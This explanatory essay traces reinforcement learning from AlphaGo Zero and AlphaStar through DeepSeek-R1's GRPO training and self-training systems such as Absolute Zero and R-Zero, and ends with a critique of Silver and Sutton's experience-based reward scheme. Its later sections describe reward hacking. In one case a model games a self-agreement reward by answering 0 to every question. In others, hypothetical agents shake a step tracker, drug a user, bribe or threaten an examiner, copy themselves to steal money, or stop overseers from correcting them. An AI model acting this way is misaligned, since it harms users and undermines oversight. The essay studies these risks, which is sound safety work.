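All these programs could practise in a perfect simulator. MuZero could plan without one, but still needed it for practice. If a game of Go lasts about 150 moves, AlphaGo Zero's first 4.9 million games involved more than a trillion simulations. Each took little computation and showed the effect of every move correctly. A robot that learns by handling real objects gets far fewer attempts, and an agent that predicts the results of its actions can get them wrong.

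The rules of these games also determine who won, without anyone having to judge whether the play was good. Even two players who move at random will finish a game of Go with a winner, so AlphaGo Zero had something to learn from its first game. A program that typed random characters in the hope of producing "102" would rarely succeed, so it would rarely have anything to learn from.

The games were also two-player and zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. In such a game, if both players can see everything and chance plays no part, each position s has a single optimal value:

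v*(s) = max over a of −v*(s′)

Here s′ is the position after move a, valued from the opponent's side. The minus sign is there because whatever is good for the opponent is bad for the player. A player who follows this rule perfectly will get at least v*(s) against any opponent, because an opponent's mistakes can only help the player.

This is why a program that has only played itself can beat people without any data on how they play. The guarantee doesn't hold in cooperative games, because a partner's unfamiliar habits can ruin a good plan. Even in Go, real programs only approximate perfect play, so they can have blind spots. Silver and colleagues described AlphaGo Zero's approach as most directly applicable to zero-sum games of perfect information.

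### AlphaStar's continued use of human games

StarCraft II, a video game in which players build armies and fight in real time, meets several of these conditions. The game's software is an exact simulator, every match has a clear result, and two-player matches are zero-sum. But players cannot see everything their opponent is doing, and they choose among roughly 10²⁶ possible actions at each of thousands of steps. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the game, did not search ahead.

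Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues explain in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* why exploration was so difficult. Suppose a program has learned to fight well with ground troops. If it starts building aircraft, it will lose more often at first because it does not yet know how to use them. To discover that aircraft can win, it would have to find a long and precise sequence of actions by chance, and reinforcement learning would make it less likely to repeat most of the attempts along the way.

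DeepMind got around this with 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. AlphaStar first learned to imitate them, which placed it above 84% of ranked players. During RL, a penalty based on KL divergence discouraged it from moving away from the imitating policy. In some games it also received extra reward for following a strategy taken from a human game, such as the order in which a player made their first 20 buildings and units.

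Vinyals and colleagues measured what each use of human data contributed. On the scale below, a program that does nothing scores 0 and the game's easiest built-in opponent scores 418.

| Training | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| RL without human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then RL | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for leaving human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |

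Without human data, the program was worse than the easiest built-in opponent. When it started from imitation of human play, RL by itself added only 84 points. The penalty that kept it close to human play added another 380, so most of the benefit of RL depended on that constraint. These were smaller experiments, on one map and with one pairing of the game's three factions. A simulator and a clear winner were not enough at that scale, but the results do not rule out that self-play from nothing could work with far more computing power.

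StarCraft strategies can also form cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors. A program that plays only against the latest version of itself can go round such a cycle forever, losing the ability to beat strategies it has already faced. DeepMind therefore trained AlphaStar in a league of almost 900 players, most of them saved copies from earlier in training. It trained some players in the league only to find weaknesses in the main programs. After 44 days, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of human players.

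Human data seems to have affected AlphaStar's style too. AlphaStar could select any group of units anywhere on the map, which is hard for people, but it did not appear to exploit this advantage. Vinyals and colleagues attribute this to the prior it learned from human data.

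## DeepSeek-R1-Zero and learning from checkable answers

Like AlphaStar, DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from a network trained on human data. It was then trained on questions whose answers a program can check, an approach called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

DeepSeek chose not to train R1-Zero on worked solutions after pretraining because it suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model tried. Human solutions also tend to leave out the checking and rethinking that went into them. But the pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code, so the base model (the model produced by pretraining) had already learned from a great deal of written human reasoning.

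### How GRPO compares answers

The model writes a group of answers to each question, and a rule scores them for correctness and for putting the reasoning and the answer in their proper places. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then gives each answer i an *advantage*, which measures how its reward rᵢ compares with the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

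Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. Leaving out the reward for format, the rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The advantages are:

Correct answers: (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73

Wrong answers: (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58

Training makes the two correct answers more probable and the six wrong ones less probable. If only one answer had been correct, its advantage would have been 2.65, so a rare success has a larger effect. If all eight answers had been wrong or all had been right, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from them.

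GRPO adjusts the network's weights θ to increase this quantity, averaged over questions and answers:

J(θ) = average of [min(ρᵢ × Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Aᵢ)] − β × KL(π‖π_ref)

- ρᵢ is the probability that the current policy π gives to answer i, divided by the probability the answer had when the model wrote it.
- clip keeps this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε.
- π_ref is a reference copy of the model, and β sets the penalty for moving away from it.

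The clipping prevents one group of answers from changing the model too much. With ε at 0.2, a correct answer in the example contributes 1.2 × 1.73 = 2.08 once it has become 20% more probable, and making it even more probable adds nothing. DeepSeek loosened the clipping by setting ε to 10 for the first round of RL on the later DeepSeek-R1, because tight clipping discarded too much of the training signal.

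The KL penalty was much weaker than the one that kept AlphaStar close to human play. DeepSeek set the penalty coefficient β to 0.001 and replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps of a 10,400-step run. The penalty therefore slowed the model's changes but did not keep it close to the pretrained model.

An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network of similar size to estimate the value of a partly written answer. This takes extra computation, and the value is hard to estimate when the model may later reject what it has just written. GRPO doesn't need this network because it uses the group's average reward as the baseline.

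The advantage applies to the whole answer, so when a correct answer contains a bad step, training makes that step more probable too. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) concludes that rewarding only the final answer is not enough to produce reasoning that readers can verify.

### Higher scores and longer reasoning

During training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers to each question raised it to 86.7%. These figures come from *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the version published in Nature. The 77.9% figure differs from the one in the first preprint.

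The base model's training text ran to July 2024, after the exam had taken place. DeepSeek deleted texts that shared a run of ten words with a test question, but concedes that it could have missed paraphrases. DeepSeek-R1-Zero scored 88.1% on the 2024 Chinese national olympiad for high schools, which took place after the cutoff, so memorised questions can't explain most of its ability.

The model's answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, though no reward depended on length. DeepSeek contributed to the growth by doubling the maximum length to about 65,000 tokens at step 8,200, when the score and the typical length jumped. Words such as "mistake", "check" and "however" became five to seven times as common during training. "Wait" was almost absent at first and became frequent only after step 8,000. Partway through one algebra problem, the model wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's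 an aha moment I can flag here" and went back to the beginning.

*DeepSeek-R1* presents this as a strategy that the model developed by itself. RL clearly made the behavior more common, but base models already show it to some degree. A Qwen base model without RL training was given an AIME problem about the possessions of 900 residents. It calculated a negative number of people, wrote that this was impossible, and started again. It reached the correct answer, 73, on its third attempt.

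Nothing in the reward discouraged the model from mixing English and Chinese, which made its reasoning harder to read.

### Why DeepSeek-R1 brought human examples back

DeepSeek wanted a product that people would enjoy using, so for DeepSeek-R1 it brought back some of the human data it had left out. It collected correct, readable answers from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and human annotators rewrote some of them in a conversational style. A language model then rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand of these examples before starting RL.

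DeepSeek also added a language-consistency reward, equal to the proportion of words in the reasoning that belonged to the intended language. To test its effects, DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. The model mixed languages more and more when trained without the reward. Adding the reward kept the mixing under control and left mathematics scores about the same, but programming scores fell slightly.

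The table shows how scores changed from stage to stage. IF-Eval tests whether a model follows instructions about format, and AlpacaEval uses another model to judge replies to general requests.

| Model | AIME 2024 | Chinese olympiad 2024 | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 77.9 | 88.1 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| Base model after the rewritten examples | 59.0 | 58.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
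| The same, after RL with the language reward | 74.0 | 73.9 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| Final DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 78.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

The final model had also trained on about 800,000 further examples and gone through a second round of RL, which included rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. It was far better than DeepSeek-R1-Zero at following instructions and slightly better on the AIME, but its score on the Chinese olympiad stayed below DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 88.1%. All these changes together may have lowered performance on hard problems more than the language reward did by itself, though so much changed between the two models that the cause is unclear. DeepSeek suggests that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's raw reasoning may have potential beyond "the limitations of current human priors".

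### New abilities or better odds?

A higher score could mean that RL taught a model to solve new problems, or that the model now reliably produces answers it used to produce only occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to tell these apart using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

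Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves one in 10% of its attempts and the other in 2%. After RL, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Its pass@1, the ordinary average score, has risen from 6% to 45%. But its pass@256 has fallen from nearly 100% to 50%, because the base model almost always solved both problems within 256 attempts.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual problems, using several families of models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. In one experiment they used GRPO to train a Qwen model with 7 billion, then tested it on competition problems it had not practised on:

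| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

A Qwen base model given many attempts solved 23 of the 30 questions on the 2024 AIME. A version trained with RL solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On a set of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model solved all but one of those.

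AIME answers are whole numbers below 1,000, so a model with enough attempts will sometimes be right by luck. To check for this, Yue and colleagues removed questions that were easy to guess, then read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. They found valid reasoning in five of the six clear cases from the base model and four of the six from the RL model. The pattern was the same in programming, where lucky guesses are very unlikely because a solution has to pass every test.

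The way GRPO calculates advantages helps explain the result. When every answer in a group is wrong, all the advantages are zero, so the model learns nothing from the problems that most require a new idea. Yue and colleagues add that most text the base model is unlikely to produce is nonsense and earns no reward, so RL reinforces what pretraining had already made likely. They call the prior a "double-edged sword" because it makes success possible but also narrows the search.

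Yue and colleagues also tested a Qwen model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, and it beat its base model however many attempts each was allowed. So the limit they found comes from the way the other models were trained, and a small network can learn more from a stronger model's reasoning than from its own trial and error.

Liu and colleagues (2025) disagree in *ProRL*, arguing that RL can add new abilities if it continues for long enough. The experiment in the table lasted 450 steps, compared with 10,400 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether a much larger run could overtake the base model. But pass@256 was falling as training continued in their experiment, so more steps of the same kind would probably not have been enough.

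*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests how RL might get past the limit. It argues that RL improves simple skills that the model can already practise successfully, and that these combine into solutions the base model did not produce. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It will get all 20 right about once in a million attempts, so even 1,000 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If practice on shorter problems raises the success rate to 90% per step, the model solves the whole problem 12% of the time. In practice, the model has gained a new ability just by becoming more reliable at each step.

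*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) agrees that standard training stalls on problems the model never solves, but argues that a curriculum can take the model further. Other evidence favours sharpening. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) attributes RL's contribution to a few decisions that the base model would not have made. It also cites Wang and colleagues' finding that, for Qwen3 models, starting the answer with a cue such as "Alright" recovers much of the gain from RL without any training. As of October 2026, the paper still described the question as debated.

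The evidence for sharpening is strong for short training runs on small models but much weaker for the largest runs, which these experiments did not cover. Even where sharpening is the right description, it fits the individual steps of an argument better than the whole argument. A model could combine familiar human steps into a proof that no person would have found.

### AlphaProof's formal proofs

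DeepSeek's training did not include proofs. DeepMind's AlphaProof, which Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, can practise on proofs because it writes them in Lean. The Lean checker determines whether a proof is valid, much as the rules of Go determined whether AlphaGo Zero had won a game.

The system needed far more problems than people had written in Lean. According to DAIR.AI's summary of the paper, DeepMind used a version of its Gemini language model to translate about one million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million formal statements. Lean checks a proof against the formal statement, so even a mistranslated problem can be a useful exercise.

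AlphaProof then learned by trying to prove these statements, using an approach modelled on AlphaZero. In doing so, it produced the 100 million proofs that Silver and Sutton describe, a thousand for every human proof it started with. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, and a separate geometry system solved a fourth. Google DeepMind (2024) reported the combined result as the first by an AI at silver-medal level.

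People wrote the original problems and the first proofs, and Gemini learned to translate from human text. But AlphaProof's reward did not depend on whether a proof resembled a human one. AlphaProof also had to get every step right, whereas DeepSeek-R1-Zero could earn full reward for a correct numerical answer reached through faulty reasoning.

### Tasks that no program can check

Lean can verify a proof, but no comparable program can verify that an essay is persuasive or that a research question is worth asking. Practice on checkable problems does not seem to carry over to such tasks automatically. In DeepSeek-R1's first round of RL, which focused on reasoning, the AIME score rose by 15 points and the AlpacaEval score by less than 6. Most of the later improvement on AlpacaEval came in the second round, when DeepSeek added a reward model for helpfulness.

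A reward model can score any reply, but the language model being trained can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. When DeepSeek trained against its helpfulness model for too long, the reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the second round's 1,700 steps. For tasks without a reliable check, Guo and colleagues used human annotation and a few hundred steps of RL, and they consider larger-scale RL on such tasks an unsolved problem. Systems that generate their own tasks also need a way to check the answers.

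The difference may be growing. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They asked frontier agents to do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. They call these first results and plan to repeat the test with better models. Missing rewards may not have caused the rejections, since open-ended research is also longer and messier than an exam question. But the rejections fit what one would expect from this kind of training, because a program can check whether an agent's code runs but not whether the experiment answered the question.

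## Systems that set their own tasks and rewards

People wrote the questions that DeepSeek-R1-Zero practised on and supplied the answers. Several research groups have since trained language models that write their own questions, and some of these models also mark their own answers.

### How Absolute Zero trains itself

In Absolute Zero, one language model writes programming exercises as the "proposer" and attempts them as the "solver". For example, the proposer might write a program that adds up the squares of a list of numbers and pick [1, 2, 3] as the input. Python runs the program and returns 14, so the exercise has a reliable answer that no person worked out. The system rejects programs that crash or use risky software packages.

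Each of the three exercise types hides a different part from the solver:

- In deduction, the solver sees the program and the input, and predicts the output, 14.
- In abduction, it sees the program and the 14, and looks for an input. Python accepts any input that works, so [3, 2, 1] is also correct.
- In induction, it sees some inputs with their outputs and a short description, and writes the program. Python then tests the program on examples that the solver has not seen.

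The proposer needs a reward that leads it to write useful exercises. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out that a proposer rewarded only for the solver's failures drifts towards unsolvable noise, and one rewarded only for its successes drifts towards trivial tasks. Zhao and colleagues have the solver attempt each exercise several times, then calculate:

proposer's reward = 0 if the success rate is 0 or 1, and 1 − success rate otherwise

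If the solver succeeds in two of eight attempts, the proposer earns 1 − 2/8 = 0.75, and if it succeeds in seven, the proposer earns 0.125. The proposer earns nothing if the solver always fails or always succeeds. A single success earns the most, 0.875, so the rule favours exercises that the solver can only just solve. The solver earns 1 for each correct answer, and RL trains the same network on both rewards.

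Absolute Zero's best version with 7 billion parameters averaged 50.4 across coding and mathematics benchmarks, compared with 48.6 for the strongest comparable model, which was trained on 57,000 human-curated examples. On mathematics alone, some models trained on human mathematics questions did better, with averages as high as 45.8 against Absolute Zero's 39.1. But Absolute Zero's mathematics average rose by 15.2 points even though it had practised only programming. In a test on a related model, not training it to propose good exercises lowered the overall score by only 1.4 points.

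A Llama model trained this way sometimes wrote worrying things in its reasoning, in one case that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment" and conclude that such systems still need human oversight. A few passages like this do not show that the model had acquired such a goal. The sentence resembles science fiction that could have been in the pretraining data. The reward depended only on the exercises, so it neither encouraged nor discouraged such statements.

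### R-Zero, SPIRAL and their successors

Python cannot mark a question written in ordinary language. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, get around this by letting the model supply the answers too. They make two copies of a pretrained model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers each one ten times. The Solver's most common answer then serves as the answer key. If p is the share of answers that match it, the Challenger earns

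1 − 2 × |p − ½|

minus a penalty for questions worded like others in the same batch. Before the penalty, a question on which five of the ten answers agree earns 1, one with three earns 0.6, and one with ten earns nothing. The Solver then trains on questions where between three and seven answers agreed, and the cycle repeats. After three rounds, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters had improved from 42.6 to 49.1 on average across seven mathematics benchmarks.

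R-Zero uses no human-written questions, but people wrote the instructions for its Challenger to act as an expert who writes competition problems and to aim for problems that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve. The Challenger can follow these instructions only because it learned about such competitions in pretraining.

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) is closer to AlphaGo Zero, because the rules of a game provide its reward. It had a language model play itself at noughts and crosses, a simple negotiation game, and Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards. The first player at noughts and crosses has an advantage, so the training algorithm subtracts the average result for that role from each result. If the first player averages 0.3 and the second −0.3, a win worth 1 counts as 0.7 for the first player and 1.3 for the second. Without this correction, the model stopped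 writing out its reasoning after about 200 training steps.

Playing these games raised a Qwen3 model's average on eight reasoning benchmarks from 34.0 to 44.5. Imitating 25,000 games played by a larger model raised it only to 39.7. Playing only Kuhn poker, a three-card game, raised it to 43.4. Kuhn poker seems unlikely to teach much competition mathematics, so the games probably helped the model use what it had learned in pretraining.

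Researchers have extended these methods to other kinds of task. *MM-Zero* (2026) trains models that reason about images, *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains search agents, and *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge for tasks that no program can check. *INFUSER* (2026) and *Evolve on Graph* (2026) base their questions on outside sources. All five start from pretrained models, and the table shows what else they need.

| System | How it makes tasks | What it needs besides a pretrained model |
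|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Writes Python exercises | Python, three exercise types |
| R-Zero | Writes mathematics questions | Instructions describing competition problems |
| SPIRAL | Plays against itself | Three games and their rules |
| *MM-Zero* | Draws images with code and asks about them | Programming languages to draw with |
| *Dr. Zero* | Writes questions that require searching | Material to search |
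| *INFUSER* | Writes questions from documents | A collection of documents |
| *Evolve on Graph* | Turns chains of linked facts into questions | A database of linked facts |
| *J-Zero* | Writes tasks, some with no checkable answer | Ready-made pairs of better and worse replies |

Several newer systems therefore rely on more outside information than R-Zero did. *Query-Conditioned Test-Time Self-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) says the same of SPICE, an earlier system that also draws on human documents, and describes fully self-driven improvement as an open direction.

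### When a model marks its own answers

R-Zero's majority vote is one of two common ways to compute a reward from a model's own output, according to *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026). The other uses the model's confidence, which one version measures by averaging the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token it wrote. An answer whose tokens each had a probability of 0.9 scores −0.11, and one at 0.5 scores −0.69, so training favours high-confidence answers. Both methods assume that a model's frequent or high-confidence answers are usually correct.

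When that assumption fails, training can make an error permanent. Suppose a model answers 17 × 6 with 112 (wrong) 60% of the time and 102 (right) 40% of the time. In a sample of nine answers, five are 112 and four are 102. The majority vote gives each 112 a reward of 1 and each 102 a reward of 0. Under GRPO, the algorithm that trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, each wrong answer then has an advantage of 0.89 and each right answer −1.12, so training makes the right answer rarer.

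The model also becomes less likely to correct itself later:

| Probability of answering 102 | Chance that 102 wins a vote of nine |
|---|---|
| 40% | 27% |
| 30% | 10% |
| 20% | 2% |

If the model had started with 102 at 60%, the same process would usually have led it to the right answer. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves more generally that, under a majority-vote reward, the probability of the model's most likely answer approaches 1 as training continues, whether or not that answer is correct.

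A model can also learn to earn reward by giving the same wrong answer every time. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small Qwen model that was trained on science questions with rewards for agreeing with itself. Asked how much sucrose a solution needed, it worked out the correct answer, 68.4 grams, but then gave 0 as its final answer. It did the same on a question about a spinning wheel. Because every attempt ended in 0, the answers agreed and all earned full reward. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) explains that this behavior spreads because a change that pushes every answer towards 0 increases reward on all the questions at once, while a change that helps with one question increases reward only on that question.

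He et al. found that training on a small set of questions avoided a collapse even when all the model's initial majority answers were wrong.

### Improvement from random rewards

Some models improve even when the reward contains no information about the answer. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) assigned rewards at random to a Qwen2.5 mathematics model with 7 billion parameters. Its score on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers.

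Shao and colleagues trace this to GRPO's clipping. If the limit is a 20% rise for each token, a token with a probability of 0.02 reaches it at 0.024. A token at 0.9 would reach it at 1.08, which is impossible, so the limit never applies to it. Over many random updates, this makes the model do more of what it already tended to do. Qwen tended to reason by writing code without running it, and the share of its answers that did this rose from 65% to over 90%. Random rewards often failed to help Llama and OLMo models, which had different habits.

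*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues instead that the Qwen model had seen the test problems in pretraining. On newly generated arithmetic problems, the model improved steadily only when the rewards were correct. There is good evidence that it had memorised much of MATH-500. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), when given the first 60% of each problem, it could complete 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. But memorisation may not fully explain the effect. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) attributes it to changes in how varied the model's outputs are. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo model with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens, and the results depended sharply on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a maths problem. The instruction alone may therefore bring out abilities the model already has.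 *Checking the Checkers* still considered the dispute open in October 2026.

Whichever explanation is right, a higher score for a Qwen2.5 model on an old benchmark is weak evidence that its training taught it anything new. This applies to Absolute Zero, whose main results come from Qwen2.5 models and include MATH-500. Its gain of 3.2 points on a Llama model is smaller but harder to attribute to something other than learning. A fairer test of any self-training method would also train the same model with random rewards for the same number of steps, then compare the two versions on new problems.

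### Curiosity and learned learning rules

An agent can also reward itself for finding something new. In a common version of curiosity, the agent predicts what it will observe next and earns more reward the larger its error. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda et al., 2018) tested this in 54 environments. In many Atari games, agents with no access to the score still learned to score well, because playing badly sends the agent back to the opening, which it can already predict. But when the researchers put a television showing random pictures in a maze, exploration slowed sharply. The agent could never learn to predict the next picture, so it kept earning reward by watching.

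In all these systems, people designed the algorithm that turns rewards into changes in the network. A DeepMind team led by Junhyuk Oh, who later cofounded Ineffable Intelligence, automated this step in *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025). A second network determined how agents learned from their experience, and an outer training loop adjusted that network to increase the reward earned across many agents and environments. The resulting learning rule beat the best human-designed rules on Atari games and also worked well in environments that weren't used to discover it. People still chose the environments and defined the rewards.

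### How long the improvement lasts

Models that mark their own answers usually improve quickly and then get worse. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained a Qwen2.5 model on about 17,400 competition problems, rewarding it for matching its own most common answer. At first it improved about as fast as a model trained with the true answers. Its score roughly doubled, peaked after 400 to 600 steps, and then collapsed. By the end it wrote almost random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every question. Stopping at the peak avoids the collapse, but finding the peak requires some questions with known answers.

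He and colleagues found the same rise and fall with every reward they tested that came from the model's own votes or confidence. The timing depended mainly on the pretrained model, not on the details of the method.

R-Zero improves a model for about three rounds before performance declines. In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran it for ten rounds on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The average mathematics score rose from 46.2 to 49.1 in round three, then fell to 34.6. AlphaGo Zero could improve through 29 million games partly because the rules of Go determined the winner as accurately in the last game as in the first, whereas R-Zero's answer key becomes less accurate as training continues. Huang and colleagues estimated that 79% of its answers were correct in the first round and 63% in the third. By the tenth, according to Li and colleagues, only 2% of its answers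 to properly posed questions were correct.

The questions also deteriorate. The share that made sense fell from 76.5% in round one to 39.5% in round five. Li and colleagues found that discarding questions with very little agreement lowered the round-five share further, to 27.6%. Huang and colleagues had hoped this filter would remove the bad questions. Like the random television, a question with a missing condition can keep looking like a useful challenge, because the Solver's answers can keep disagreeing however much it learns.

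To test whether invalid questions harm training, Li and colleagues trained the same model on two versions of a set of 1,273 questions. The original version contained 507 invalid questions, which a stronger model repaired for the second. The model's final score was 49.9 with the repaired version and 46.5 with the original.

R-Zero also generates repetitive questions. In round five, three types made up 59.5% of the questions sampled. The repetition penalty missed many of them because it compares wording, and the Challenger kept rewording the same problem.

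Models that learn from their own output risk losing variety. *RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates this with a die. Ten rolls of a fair die have a 16% chance of including no 2. If that happens and the die is reweighted to match those rolls, it will never land on 2 again. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained two language models on their own text for ten generations. The way the text built meaning from its parts became more regular at first, then less regular. Keeping only text that succeeded at a task sustained the gain in regularity, while discarding text at random did not.

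Li and colleagues' remedy, R-Quest, also depends on better selection. It trains the Solver to reject invalid questions and uses a frozen copy of the original model to spot repeated ones. R-Quest scored above R-Zero's peak in every round and reached its highest score, 51.9, in the tenth. But the Solver first had to learn to identify invalid questions from examples labelled by GPT-5.6-Sol, a much stronger model.

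## Rewards taken from the world and corrected by users

R-Quest relied on a stronger model's labels. An agent that goes beyond every existing model and expert will have no such teacher, so Silver and Sutton want its rewards to come from measurements of the world. They list more than twenty quantities that could serve as rewards, including exam results, sales, energy consumption and likes. They cite an argument that maximising even one of these in a complex environment might be enough to produce broad intelligence, because it takes many different skills. But an agent that maximises sales is little use to someone who wants to learn Spanish, so they also sketch a way for users to steer the reward.

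### Two nested optimisation problems

In the sketch, a neural network receives the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs a single number, the reward. The network might combine heart rate, sleep duration and steps taken for a user who wants to get fitter, or return exam results for one who wants to learn Spanish. Users also report how satisfied they are, and training uses these reports to improve how the network selects or combines the signals.

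Silver and Sutton call this *bi-level optimisation*, with user feedback at the top level and signals from the environment below. They give no formula, but in the simplest version the reward is a weighted sum of n measurements x:

r = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The inner problem is ordinary RL. For a given set of weights w, it looks for the policy that earns the most reward:

π(w) = the policy that maximises the expected total of r

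The outer problem is to find the weights whose policy users like best:

w* = the weights that maximise users' expected satisfaction with π(w)

The inner loop can run continuously without supervision, and the outer loop needs only an occasional rating, so a little human data could guide a great deal of autonomous learning. A footnote in the chapter gives another interpretation, in which user feedback is the agent's only real objective and r is a means of achieving it.

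### The coach and the paint shaker

Steven Byrnes, who works full-time on how to align RL agents of roughly this kind, attacked the scheme within weeks, in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). In one of his examples, a fitness agent takes the user's step tracker and attaches it to a paint shaker. Some invented weekly figures show how the two loops would respond:

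| | Steps recorded | Heart-rate improvement | Satisfaction before discovery | Satisfaction after discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest coaching | 8 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Shaking the tracker | 30 | 0 | 8 | 1 |

If the reward counts only steps, shaking earns 30 and coaching earns 8, so the inner loop learns to shake. The user is delighted with the figures and rates the agent 8.

The outer loop could prevent this by moving most of the weight to resting heart rate, which a paint shaker does nothing for. With a weight of 0.1 on steps and 0.9 on heart rate, the rewards are:

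Coaching: 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.4

Shaking: 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 0 = 3.0

The inner loop would now learn to coach. But the outer loop scores weights by user satisfaction, and until the user discovers the shaker, the steps-only weights score 8 and the better weights score 7. The outer loop therefore keeps the steps-only weights, and it would have moved away from the better ones if it had started with them. The correction begins only after the user discovers the shaker, when the steps-only weights drop to 1 and the better weights stay at 7.

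Averaging satisfaction over a long period helps. If the user finds out after 10 weeks, the shaker's average for the year is (10 × 8 + 42 × 1)/52 = 2.3, far below 7. The shaking would have to go unnoticed for at least 45 of the 52 weeks to come out ahead. So the scheme can handle frauds that users notice reasonably soon. Someone who has sat at a desk all week will doubt a record step count, but a learner may take years to notice that a Spanish tutor taught only what was on the exam.

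### The case that bad rewards can be corrected

Silver and Sutton list three safety benefits of agents that learn from their own experience. An agent can notice that it is upsetting people and change its behaviour, people can often correct a bad reward function gradually by trial and error, and the time physical experiments take may slow AI self-improvement.

They illustrate gradual correction with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a system that uses up the Earth to maximise the number of paperclips. They argue that if signs of human concern could change the reward, it would change long before that happened. In a fuller version that Silver gave on a DeepMind podcast, quoted by Byrnes, the system's overall goal is human well-being, and paperclips are only one of the signals it currently pursues. As soon as the paperclips started to upset people, the system would switch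 to a different combination of signals.

The chapter compares this to how people set goals for each other and revise them when somebody exploits them. It concedes that, as with human goal-setting, there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". Silver said on the podcast that he did not claim to have the answers and that an enormous amount of research remained.

The comparison with people is good, but it depends on conditions that the chapter does not discuss. A sales manager who learns that staff have been inventing customers can change the bonus scheme. This works because the manager can check whether the customers exist and the staff can't stop the new scheme from taking effect. Byrnes argues that a sufficiently capable agent would remove both conditions.

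### Byrnes's "snake pit"

The shaken tracker is an example of *reward hacking*, also called specification gaming, in which a system obtains high reward in a way its designer did not want. In his Stanford lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) compares it to the story of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then turned his food and his daughter to gold.

Byrnes illustrates the bi-level scheme with two big buttons on a wall, marked "good" and "bad". A small learning system inside the reward function uses the button presses to set perhaps 100 weights on inputs such as the user's body mass index or a company's profits. His main objection is that every setting of those weights would reward something dangerous if the agent were capable enough, so adjusting them, however cleverly, would not remove the danger.

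The fitness example shows what he means. The weights that ruled out the paint shaker would not stop an agent from slipping the user a beta blocker, a drug that slows the heart. If the drug improved heart rate by 10 units, the agent's reward would be 0.9 × 10 = 9, about twice the reward for coaching. Rewarding exam results has similar problems. An agent with five years to teach someone Spanish could bribe or threaten the examiner. It could also make copies of itself to earn or steal money, in case the money helped it reach that goal.

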